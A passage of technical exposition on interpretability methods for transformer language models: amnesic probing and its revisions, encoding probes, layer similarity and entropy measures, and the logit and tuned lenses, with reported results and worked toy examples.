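Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. If a model needs part of speech to predict words, then erasing part of speech from its hidden states should make its predictions worse. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts with an ordinary linear probe. In the simplest case the probe decides between two labels by measuring how far a hidden state $h$ extends along one direction $w$. INLP subtracts that part:

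$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every word, so this probe gives the same output for all of them. But another probe may find the property along a different direction, so INLP trains a new probe on what remains, removes its directions too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most frequent label. The model then finishes its computation from the altered states.

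Deleting anything from a hidden state may hurt the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. As a further check, they gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output stage to see whether its performance recovered.

They applied the method to the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in the input.

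| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
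| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe finds them with more than 80% accuracy, but removing this information doesn't worsen BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. The dependency result is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions leaves only 30, and removing dimensions at random worsened predictions nearly as much.

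Part of speech mattered most for grammatical words. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about coarse part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at each layer separately and measured how much the final prediction suffered. When the words were visible, coarse part of speech and named entities both mattered most at layer 11. Removing part of speech there lowered accuracy by 41 points, although a probe could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, while probes read it accurately only toward the last layers. Elazar and colleagues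 took the visible-word result as evidence against Tenney and colleagues, who had placed parts of speech in the early layers, though they tested a 12-layer BERT and Tenney and colleagues a 24-layer one.

They also argued that removal identifies the layers responsible for processing a property. But the damage depends on how well later layers can restore the missing information, and layer 11 has only one layer above it. When they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower. After removal from higher layers, the drop was 17 to 46 points. The damage may therefore peak at layer 11 because BERT has too few layers left to rebuild the information, not because it tags parts of speech there.

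If later layers can reconstruct part of speech after INLP removes it, they don't strictly need the linearly readable version from below. They may work from word identity or from traces that INLP can't remove. When the words were hidden, however, removing part of speech at layer 2 left later probes with 33% to 42% accuracy, barely above the 32% that comes from always guessing the most frequent tag. In this case the upper layers did seem to depend on what they received, unless INLP had also removed much other information.

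That worry turned out to be justified. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the main experiment for three of the six properties and compared INLP with two gentler methods. Mean projection takes one direction per label, from the average hidden state of all other labels to the average for that label, and removes these directions in a single step. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. Either method needs only 41 directions for dependencies, where INLP needed 779 in this run. (The directions can overlap, so their number can exceed 768.)

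| Word accuracy, 94.1% before removal | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the drops for those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, random removal lowered performance by less than half a point, while targeted removal lowered it by 4 to 29 points, and supplying the correct labels restored it fully. BERT therefore seems to use syntactic information when it predicts words, but the effect for dependencies is 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the removal layer by layer, so the layer-wise results still depend on INLP and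 need the same check.

### Rebuilding hidden states from linguistic features

A property that a probe reads easily may make up very little of a hidden state. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measured a property's share of the hidden state by running the probe in reverse. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the whole hidden state from known features of a word, such as its part of speech, its depth in the parse tree and a standard vector for its meaning. Its error is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the features fail to explain.

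They measured the contribution of syntax by refitting the regression without the syntactic features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the features together leave 40% of the variation unexplained, and that this rises to 44% without syntax and 60% without word meaning. Syntax then explains 4 points of the variation that the other features can't, and word meaning explains 20. Ordinary probes don't allow this comparison, because their accuracies for different properties have no common scale. It is also hard to tell whether a probe is detecting grammar or only words that usually have one grammatical role.

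In BERT and in two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, removing the word vectors raised the error more than removing syntax did. Removing syntax still raised it, so the models' hidden states contain some syntactic information that word identity doesn't account for. This suggests that the syntax results in the probing literature aren't entirely a by-product of vocabulary. It provides little support for the pipeline, however, because lexical features consistently outweighed syntactic ones, even in the higher layers.

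The sharpest contrast between layers came from a version of wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues trained to identify speakers. In layers 9 to 12, speaker identity accounted for almost all of the explained variation and speech sounds for almost none. An ordinary probe could still identify the speech sounds from those layers well above chance.

The sizes of these contributions depend on how many features each group has and how rich those features are. They don't measure how much the model uses the features either, because a later layer may rely on a direction along which hidden states hardly vary and ignore one along which they vary a lot. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational for this reason.

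### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

If probes find the syntax that models rely on, models with better probe scores should make better grammatical choices. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. These were 21 left-to-right models (including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), 7 relatives of BERT, and 4 versions of T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder.

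They trained three syntax probes on parsed newspaper text:

- The structural probe maps hidden states into a space where the distance between two words should match the number of steps between them in the parse tree.
- The orthogonal structural probe has the same goal but may only rotate the space and stretch its axes.
- The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on.

A probe might score well simply because the model is good, so they added a control probe for something other than syntax. It had to recover the distance between two words in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context, and compared only words with the same part of speech.

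For each syntax probe, they picked the best layer of each model. For the structural probe, that layer was mostly in the first half of the stack. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, in 13 groups of phenomena, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They ran the probes on the grammatical sentences and compared the probe scores with each model's accuracy on the pairs.

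Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted for chance fit), the orthogonal probe's for under 4% and the head-word probe's for none. None of these relationships was statistically significant. The scores did not predict accuracy even on subject-verb agreement, where a model would seem to need the link between subject and verb. The only significant results came from two of the three probes, on agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. But the control probe, which has nothing to do with grammar, also significantly predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, so isolated results like these may be accidental.

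Agarwal and colleagues then checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult sets, whether the structural probe had found the one link in the parse that should decide the pair. In three of the four sets, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded where the other failed on 40% to 60% of the sentences, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose parses were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

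The paper concludes that probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests, which goes further than the evidence. The study has only 32 data points, and many of the models score high on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to predict. A model can also get an agreement pair right without a full parse, for instance by matching the verb to the nearest noun. Because the study didn't change any hidden states, it can't rule out that a particular model uses the syntax that a probe finds in it. The results do undermine the practice of treating a probe score as a measure of a model's grammatical ability.

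### What a probe score can support

Tenney and colleagues warned in their original paper that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used", and that a pattern may be present even if a probe doesn't find it. They recommended combining probes with studies of behaviour. Much of the later criticism therefore applies to how others interpreted their results.

A successful probe does show the minimum that can be read from a layer. If a linear probe tags 90% of words correctly at layer 4, then a simple method can extract at least that much from the layer, and so can any later component of the model that works in a similar way. Sometimes this is all we need to know. For example, someone checking whether a model's hidden states reveal a speaker's identity needs to know what an outsider could extract, whether or not the model uses it.

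A failed probe is weaker evidence. Elazar and colleagues write that a model can't use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance, but this holds only if the part of the model that reads the property is no more powerful than the probe. The exclusive-or example showed that a feed-forward part can be more powerful than a linear probe.

Probes give direct evidence on only one of the three claims about layers, the order claim, and that evidence applies only to the kind of probe used. In ELMo, the layer that scores best for parts of speech changes when probes are judged by selectivity instead of accuracy. Testing the dependence claim requires intervening at a lower layer and measuring the effect at a higher one. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing information layer by layer, but their tool often destroyed too much. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Tucker, Qian and Levy, who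 altered hidden states to erase what a probe had identified. This changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but not reliably across models and probes.

For the transport claim, a probe can at most show at which layers a fact is available.

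## Comparing layers by information content and similarity

Probing requires researchers to choose a property and label a corpus with it, but they can also compare layers without linguistic labels. They can estimate how much information a hidden state still contains about the input word, how much it already contains about the output word, or how similar the hidden states of different layers are. These comparisons suggest that the information that builds up toward the top of a transformer depends largely on the task it was trained for.

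### One architecture, three training tasks

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three transformers with the same six-layer architecture, each on a different task. One predicted the next word from left to right, as GPT does. Another predicted masked words, as BERT does. The third was the encoder of a translation system, which reads the source sentence and passes its hidden states to a decoder that writes the translation.

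The models had the same training data and random starting weights, so the task was the main difference between them, although the masked model trained for a fixed million steps and the others only until they stopped improving. The patterns below held across two language pairs, datasets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, and several sets of random starting weights.

Voita and colleagues wanted the mutual information between a token and the hidden state at its position. That is easy to calculate for things we can count, but a hidden state here consists of 512 continuous numbers and practically never repeats. They therefore turned the hidden states into something countable:

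1. Collect the hidden states over 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, separately for each layer.
2. Sort them into 10,000 clusters of similar states.
3. Count how often each token $t$ falls into each cluster $c$, and calculate

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose two tokens, "is" and "was", are equally frequent and are sorted into two clusters of equal size. If one cluster contains every "is" and the other every "was", the cluster identifies the token, and the mutual information between cluster and token is 1 bit. If one cluster is three-quarters "is" and the other three-quarters "was", it drops to 0.19 bits. If both clusters are evenly mixed, it is zero.

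### What each model loses and gains

In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. The translation encoder also lost information about the current token, but much less. The masked model lost information about the current token in the lower layers and recovered it in the top two.

These patterns make sense given what each model has to produce. In the left-to-right model, the current word is useful only as far as it helps to predict the next one. A translation decoder needs information about which words the source sentence contains. The masked model has to predict the word at the position itself, but the input there is unreliable in training because a mask or a random word may have replaced the original. When Voita and colleagues examined only the positions with a random replacement, they found that information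 about the replacement fell toward the top layers and information about the original word rose.

They checked the result using nearest neighbours instead of clusters. For each of 100 words they took 1,000 occurrences, mixed in 9,000 occurrences of easily confused words, and counted how often the closest hidden states belonged to the same word. The curves looked very similar. This check isn't fully independent, since it also relies on distances between hidden states, but it can be applied to other properties.

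One of these was the supertag, a grammatical label that specifies what a word combines with on its left and right. In the left-to-right model, the left half of the label first became more prominent in the hidden states, then less prominent as the right half emerged. The model seems to have worked out the syntax of the text so far and then shifted to predicting what comes next. This is compatible with the dependence claim, because the model may have used the syntax to make its prediction. But it doesn't fit the idea that the model keeps adding to its analysis of the sentence from layer to layer.

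The same account explains an older result by Blevins and colleagues on recurrent networks. Their probes for phrase structure improved up to a certain layer of a language model and then got worse, but in a translation encoder they improved all the way to the top. The account also supports the suspicion of de Vries and colleagues that BERT's top layers return to representing individual words because BERT is trained to restore masked words. A claim such as "the upper layers hold the meaning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training task.

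### How a position can regain information

The data processing inequality applies to all positions of a layer together, so the recovery in the masked model doesn't violate it. Suppose attention copies the identity of "cat" to the next position, a later layer overwrites it at the original position, and attention then brings it back. The original position lost the information and regained it, but the layer as a whole had it throughout. The surrounding words can also make "cat" easy to predict. Voita and colleagues concluded that the recovered information came from other tokens in the context.

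The information about the token may never have left its position. The clustering method groups hidden states by overall distance, so it misses differences that are small compared with the rest of the variation. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 for "is" and −1 for "was", and another is +10 or −10 depending on the context. Two clusters will then separate the contexts, and the estimate for the token will be 0 bits, although the first number alone identifies it. If a later layer enlarges the first number, the estimate rises again without any information moving between positions.

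For left-to-right models, we have good reason to think that the loss is at least partly of this kind. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the top hidden state almost surely still identifies the current token, so a falling cluster estimate shows that the token's identity is becoming less prominent, not that it is gone. The estimate measures what Xu and colleagues call usable information, for one rather crude predictor. Voita and colleagues warn that mutual information is difficult to estimate from samples in so many dimensions, and they switched to another method for the rest of their analysis.

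### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of measurements of the same objects, here the hidden states of the same tokens at two layers or in two models. It finds a direction in each set such that the tokens' values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next most strongly correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Voita and colleagues used a version that averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the hidden states. A similarity of 1 means that one set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 means no correlation.

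Voita and colleagues ran 5,000 sentences through all the models. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different random starts. The masked model and the translation encoder were more similar to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the hidden states less than the one before. The other two models didn't show this steady decline, which Voita and colleagues attribute to those models having to discard one kind of information and build another.

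They also measured how much tokens influence each other. They stopped the other positions from attending to a chosen token at one layer and measured how much those positions changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder and in all layers of the left-to-right model. When they retrained these two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. They think overfitting probably caused it. So even a large difference between layers may come from a detail of training and have little to do with how language is organised.

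Canonical correlation doesn't change when a layer is linearly re-encoded. This makes it useful for comparing models whose dimensions have no common order, but a feed-forward part is nonlinear, so it may produce quite different outputs from the re-encoded version.

### Middle layers as text embeddings

If upper layers specialise in the training task, hidden states from lower layers may work better for other tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* with 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings (single vectors that represent whole texts). Ten tasks involved classifying texts, nine involved rating the similarity of sentences, and the rest involved clustering, ranking and matching. The models included BERT, the left-to-right transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate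 layer performed better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

This is a lenient test, because it picks the best of many layers after seeing their scores. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also tried a fixed depth. They trained linear classifiers for 24 tasks on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Using the residual stream at 60% of the depth instead of the top raised average accuracy in eight of the nine models, by at most 1.3 points, and lowered it by 1.1 points in the ninth. They had picked 60% because the best layers in these same models were around that depth.

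They got more, 2.0 to 3.5 points, from the rescaled vector that the feed-forward part receives at the same depth. Rescaling adds no information to a vector, but it changes how much each token counts when the researchers average over a text. Much of the apparent difference in quality between layers may therefore be a difference in format.

### The entropy dip and its rival explanation

Skean and colleagues tried to explain the strength of the middle layers with seven measures. Three concern how widely the hidden states spread out, and one how sharply they turn from token to token. The other three test whether a text keeps roughly the same representation after somebody introduces typing errors. The central one, prompt entropy, starts from the matrix $Z$ that has one row for each token's hidden state. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ measure how much of the total lies along each main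 direction, and

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Four token vectors of equal length at right angles to each other have an entropy of 2 bits. If all four point the same way, the entropy is 0.

Entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed high in BERT. Skean and colleagues propose that left-to-right training makes a model filter out detail in its middle layers, and that these layers work well because they balance useful information against noise. As further evidence, they compared five image transformers. The one trained to predict an image patch by patch had the same dip and did best at intermediate layers, while the other four improved up to the last layer.

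Some of their own results do not fit this explanation well. Mamba is also trained to predict text from left to right, yet its curves are flatter than Pythia's. BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last layer, although BERT compresses very little.

The entropy measure is a bigger problem. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the dip to a single token. (Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv worked on both this paper and *Layer by Layer*.) In many models, the vector at the first position becomes extremely long in the early layers, whatever the text. Making one of the four vectors in the example 100 times longer lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 0.004, even though the other three haven't changed.

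Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one dominant vector must lower the entropy in this way, then tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward part adds at the first position. The vector there stayed at a normal size, and entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Some other models, such as Pythia 410M, build up the large vector in several stages, and the dip disappeared completely only when the researchers blocked every stage. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such extreme values appear abruptly within one layer, which doesn't look like gradual abstraction.

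Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the middle layers have a distinct function. Many attention heads there put nearly all their attention on the first token, which contributes almost nothing, so the positions largely stop exchanging information. Even if they are right, low entropy isn't evidence that the model has filtered the other tokens.

A simpler explanation, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layer is weak because it is specialised for the training task. Odonnat and colleagues found support for this in image models, including ones that don't predict patch by patch. Intermediate layers helped most when the new images were very different from the training images, as with quick sketches. After they fine-tuned a model on the new task, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers, as it had in the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed.

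### Measures that disagree about the same layers

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* applied three kinds of measure to 31 models, using the texts of 30 MTEB tasks. Each text gets one vector per layer, and the measures compare how a layer arranges these vectors:

- Subspace motion finds the main directions along which the vectors vary and measures the angles between one layer's directions and another's. It also measures how sharply the path through the layers bends.
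- Neighbourhood retention takes a text's 20 nearest neighbours at two adjacent layers and divides the number they share by the number in either set. If 15 are the same, the score is 15/25 = 0.6.
- Final-layer alignment links nearby texts into groups, from fine to coarse, and calculates the mutual information between a layer's groups and those of the last layer.

On average, the path bent most sharply at 56% of the depth in embedding models with BERT-like encoders, and at 89% in embedding models built on left-to-right transformers. The paper interprets this as consistent with earlier findings that encoders concentrate their processing in the middle. But the individual encoders range from 8% to 99%. E5-large-v2 and BGE-large-en-v1.5 both have the 24-layer architecture of BERT-large, yet their sharpest bends are at 8% and 84%. The 56% average therefore describes few of the encoders, and architecture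 alone doesn't determine where the sharpest bend occurs.

The researchers then used the measures to predict, without any labelled data, which of 25 embedding models would score best on a task. They also used them to choose layers to skip in five models. For each measure, they skipped the layers that were most redundant by that measure, always keeping the three lowest and three highest layers, and recorded the change in score on three tasks.

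| Measure | Rank correlation with models' scores | Change after skipping 5% of eligible layers | After skipping 15% | After skipping 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace motion | 0.64 | −2.1% | −19.6% | −21.3% |
| Neighbourhood retention | 0.58 | −9.5% | −15.1% | −15.5% |
| Final-layer alignment | 0.52 | −5.1% | −2.4% | −6.1% |
| Random choice of layers | – | −4.8% | −5.9% | −12.1% |

Final-layer alignment was the least useful of the three measures for choosing a model, but the most useful for choosing which layers to skip when 15% or 20% of them were skipped. It is the only one that compares each layer with the final layer, which may explain this difference. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and task, and only one of the five models was a general-purpose language model, so these rankings could change in a larger test.

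Neighbourhood retention, which removes the layers that change the neighbourhoods least, did worse on average than a random choice of layers at every budget. A layer can leave the overall arrangement almost unchanged and still add information that later layers depend on. Suppose a layer changes a hidden state from (100, 0.1) to (100, −0.1). The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two vectors, is 0.999998, but if a later layer uses only the sign of the second number, the answer flips.

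## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Similarity measures don't show which words a hidden state corresponds to. To find out, researchers can apply the model's own unembedding matrix, which normally scores tokens at the final layer, to the hidden state at any layer. This is possible because hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, and it produces a ranked list of tokens. The layer where the right token first tops the list varies widely with the method used to produce the list, so it is not a reliable sign of where the answer becomes available in the model.

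### The logit lens

The simplest of these readouts is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the hidden state $h^l$ at layer $l$, rescales it the way the model rescales its last hidden state, and applies the unembedding:

$$q^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{Norm}(h^l)\, W_U\right)$$

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output. At earlier layers, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

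The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. nostalgebraist applied the lens to part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and found a common progression, though some of its phases were sometimes missing. The lowest layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, often a word with the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the token that the model would finally choose was usually near the top of the list, and the remaining layers mostly adjusted the order and the probabilities. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" for a while and then became a comma. (The abstract has "billion".)

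These readings suggested that every layer holds a provisional prediction of the next token and improves it a little. In the ladder picture, by contrast, higher layers hold a more advanced kind of information, not just a better version of the same kind. nostalgebraist thought GPT-2's design made gradual improvement of the prediction plausible, because layers only add to the residual stream, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small steps over a few big ones.

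The lens misses some of the information the model holds. In a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, and the word did stay unusually high in the ranking at that earlier position.

nostalgebraist at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input after the first layer, because the readings immediately looked more like the output than like the input. A second comparison, which readers of the post suggested, showed a much smaller jump. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, out of about 50,000. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that hidden states almost surely identify the whole prompt also counts against "discarded".

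In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) used the lens to measure how much refinement an answer needs, by comparing the layer where the correct token first ranks highest with the layer from which it stays there. In a task with many documents and one question, the two layers were further apart when the relevant document was in the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or the end.

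### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracts little from the GPT-Neo family, and tried running the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) judged that this helps GPT-Neo only partly, and reported similar trouble with BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often the input token itself, unlike in GPT-2. In one example from the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

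Belrose and colleagues also found a bias towards some tokens. They averaged the probability that the lens gives to each token over a large body of text, and did the same for the model's final output. If the final output gives "the" 4% on average, an unbiased lens should also give it 4% on average at layer 10, even if not in the same places. They measured the mismatch between the final averages $p$ and the lens's averages $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

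$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The logit lens's bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

A bias this large makes it hard to interpret the readings as beliefs that the model updates from layer to layer. Anyone who knows that the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 can predict, before seeing any text, that this probability will rise in later layers. A rational forecaster would already have corrected for a change this predictable.

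Some researchers respond by applying the lens only to later layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses it on just the last ten layers and treats the results as an indication of what can be decoded, not as causal evidence.

### A two-dimensional example

One reason for these failures is that different layers can store the same information along different directions. Imagine a model whose hidden states have only two numbers. The unembedding takes the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". Everything above the middle layer amounts to a quarter turn, which changes $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$. (The upper layers can do this in the residual stream by adding $(y - x,\, -x - y)$.)

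| Prompt asks for the capital of | Middle layer | Logit lens reading | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 1) | Rome | (1, 0) | Paris |
| Italy | (−1, 0) | Rome | (0, 1) | Rome |

The logit lens decodes the middle layer as "Rome" for both prompts, so its correct answer for Italy is a coincidence. Yet the middle layer already separates the two prompts perfectly, and the later layers only change the format of that information. The lens is also biased. If we ignore the rescaling, it gives "Rome" an average probability of 73%, compared with 50% in the final output, which is a bias of 0.17 bits.

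nostalgebraist had already pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, in which case the lens would fail. Real models do seem to drift in this way. Belrose and colleagues compared the directions along which hidden states vary at different layers of Pythia 12B. Once they had removed two extreme dimensions that appear at layer 4, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart.

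### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, learns a correction for each layer. The logit lens treats everything that later layers add as zero, but their average contribution may be far from zero, so the tuned lens adds a fixed vector $b_l$. It also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_l$, which can rotate and stretch it to match the directions that the last layer uses:

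$$q^l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{Norm}(h^l A_l + b_l)\, W_U\right)$$

Such a map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is called affine. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average divergence $D(p \,\|\, q^l)$ between the model's final output and the lens's prediction for the same text. The map starts as the logit lens and trains for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens. In the two-dimensional example, it would learn the quarter turn and read "Paris" and "Rome" correctly at the middle layer.

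The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction rather than the actual next token. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned, a problem that control tasks had exposed in probes.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the method on models of up to 20 billion parameters. The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction leaves open. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. It also removed most of the logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. A tuned-lens map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Maps from LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

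A lens can predict the output well without using the same features as the model, so Belrose and colleagues added two causal tests, both on much smaller models. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changes the lens's prediction most, where removing a direction means setting every hidden state to the average value along it. They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states and let the model finish its computation. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model's output.

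The other test, in Pythia 160M, replaced a hidden state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from an unrelated text. It then compared the resulting change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's output. The two changes were more alike at higher layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### Does the tuned lens translate or predict?

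The table above also fits a different model. Suppose that (0, 1) at the middle layer means only "France", that (−1, 0) means only "Italy", and that the quarter turn is the step in which the model looks up the capitals. The hidden states and outputs are the same as before, so the tuned lens learns the same map. The lens then outputs "Paris" at the middle layer, before the model has retrieved it, because the map performs the lookup.

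The causal tests can't distinguish a direction that represents "France" from one that represents "Paris" in rotated form. In either case, removing the direction changes the predictions of both the lens and the model.

Still, there is good evidence that the map corrects a real change of coordinates. When Belrose and colleagues applied one layer's map to another layer, the loss tended to be smaller when the two layers had more similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78). We would expect this if the map mainly corrects for drift.

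The tuned lens also does more than copy the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which researchers can calculate the true probability of each next token. Tuned-lens readings from early and middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the model's own output was. The lens had no access to the true probabilities, so its better predictions must have come from the hidden states. Similarly, Belrose and colleagues found that when prompts contained wrongly labelled examples, the lens was more accurate at some earlier layer than at the last for most models and tasks. However, its learned map may still complete a computation that the model has only prepared.

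The main objection to the tuned lens is that it can miss the intermediate steps behind an answer. For the prompt "The currency of the country where the Colosseum stands is the", a faithful readout might show "Italy" before "euro", but the tuned lens's training rewards "euro" at every layer and never "Italy". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) attributes this argument to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens (a readout based on a layer's average effect on the output). On prompts with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it does this more than the logit lens.

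An affine map can sometimes get the same answer as later layers just by adding up clues, even though it can't compute functions such as exclusive-or. Suppose a hidden state holds "France" and "capital" as separate features. The map could add one point each to "Paris", "franc" and "baguette" for "France", and one point each to "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" for "capital". "Paris" then comes first with two points, although the model hasn't combined the two features yet.

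The lens can also reveal information later than the layer where it first appears. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that no affine correction captures information that points to the answer only after a later feed-forward part has transformed it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as giving antonyms, when researchers add them to its hidden states. If these vectors contained the answers in a rotated form, a tuned lens might reveal them. The largest improvement was from 3.4% to 5.3% of the tokens it read out. However, the study used only maps without off-diagonal entries. Such maps can stretch each axis but can't rotate anything, so they couldn't have undone the quarter turn in our example either.

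A tuned lens also depends on the quality of its training target, the model's final output. *LatentLens* (2026) tested tuned lenses on models that process images, at the positions that hold parts of an image. Compared with the logit lens, tuned lenses improved results by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language and vision model and worsened them for the other three. One possible reason is that such models mainly learn to produce text, so their final output at an image position may contain little information about the image.

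Drift and skipping ahead both occur, and a single reading doesn't show which of them produced it. In terms of usable information, the tuned lens measures how much information about the model's final output affine predictors can extract from a layer. If the lens gives "Paris" at layer 10, that output is predictable from layer 10, but the model may not have retrieved "Paris" yet.

### Frequent words in the early layers

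In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to describe refinement in detail, which they call "Guess-then-Refine". They applied the lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B.

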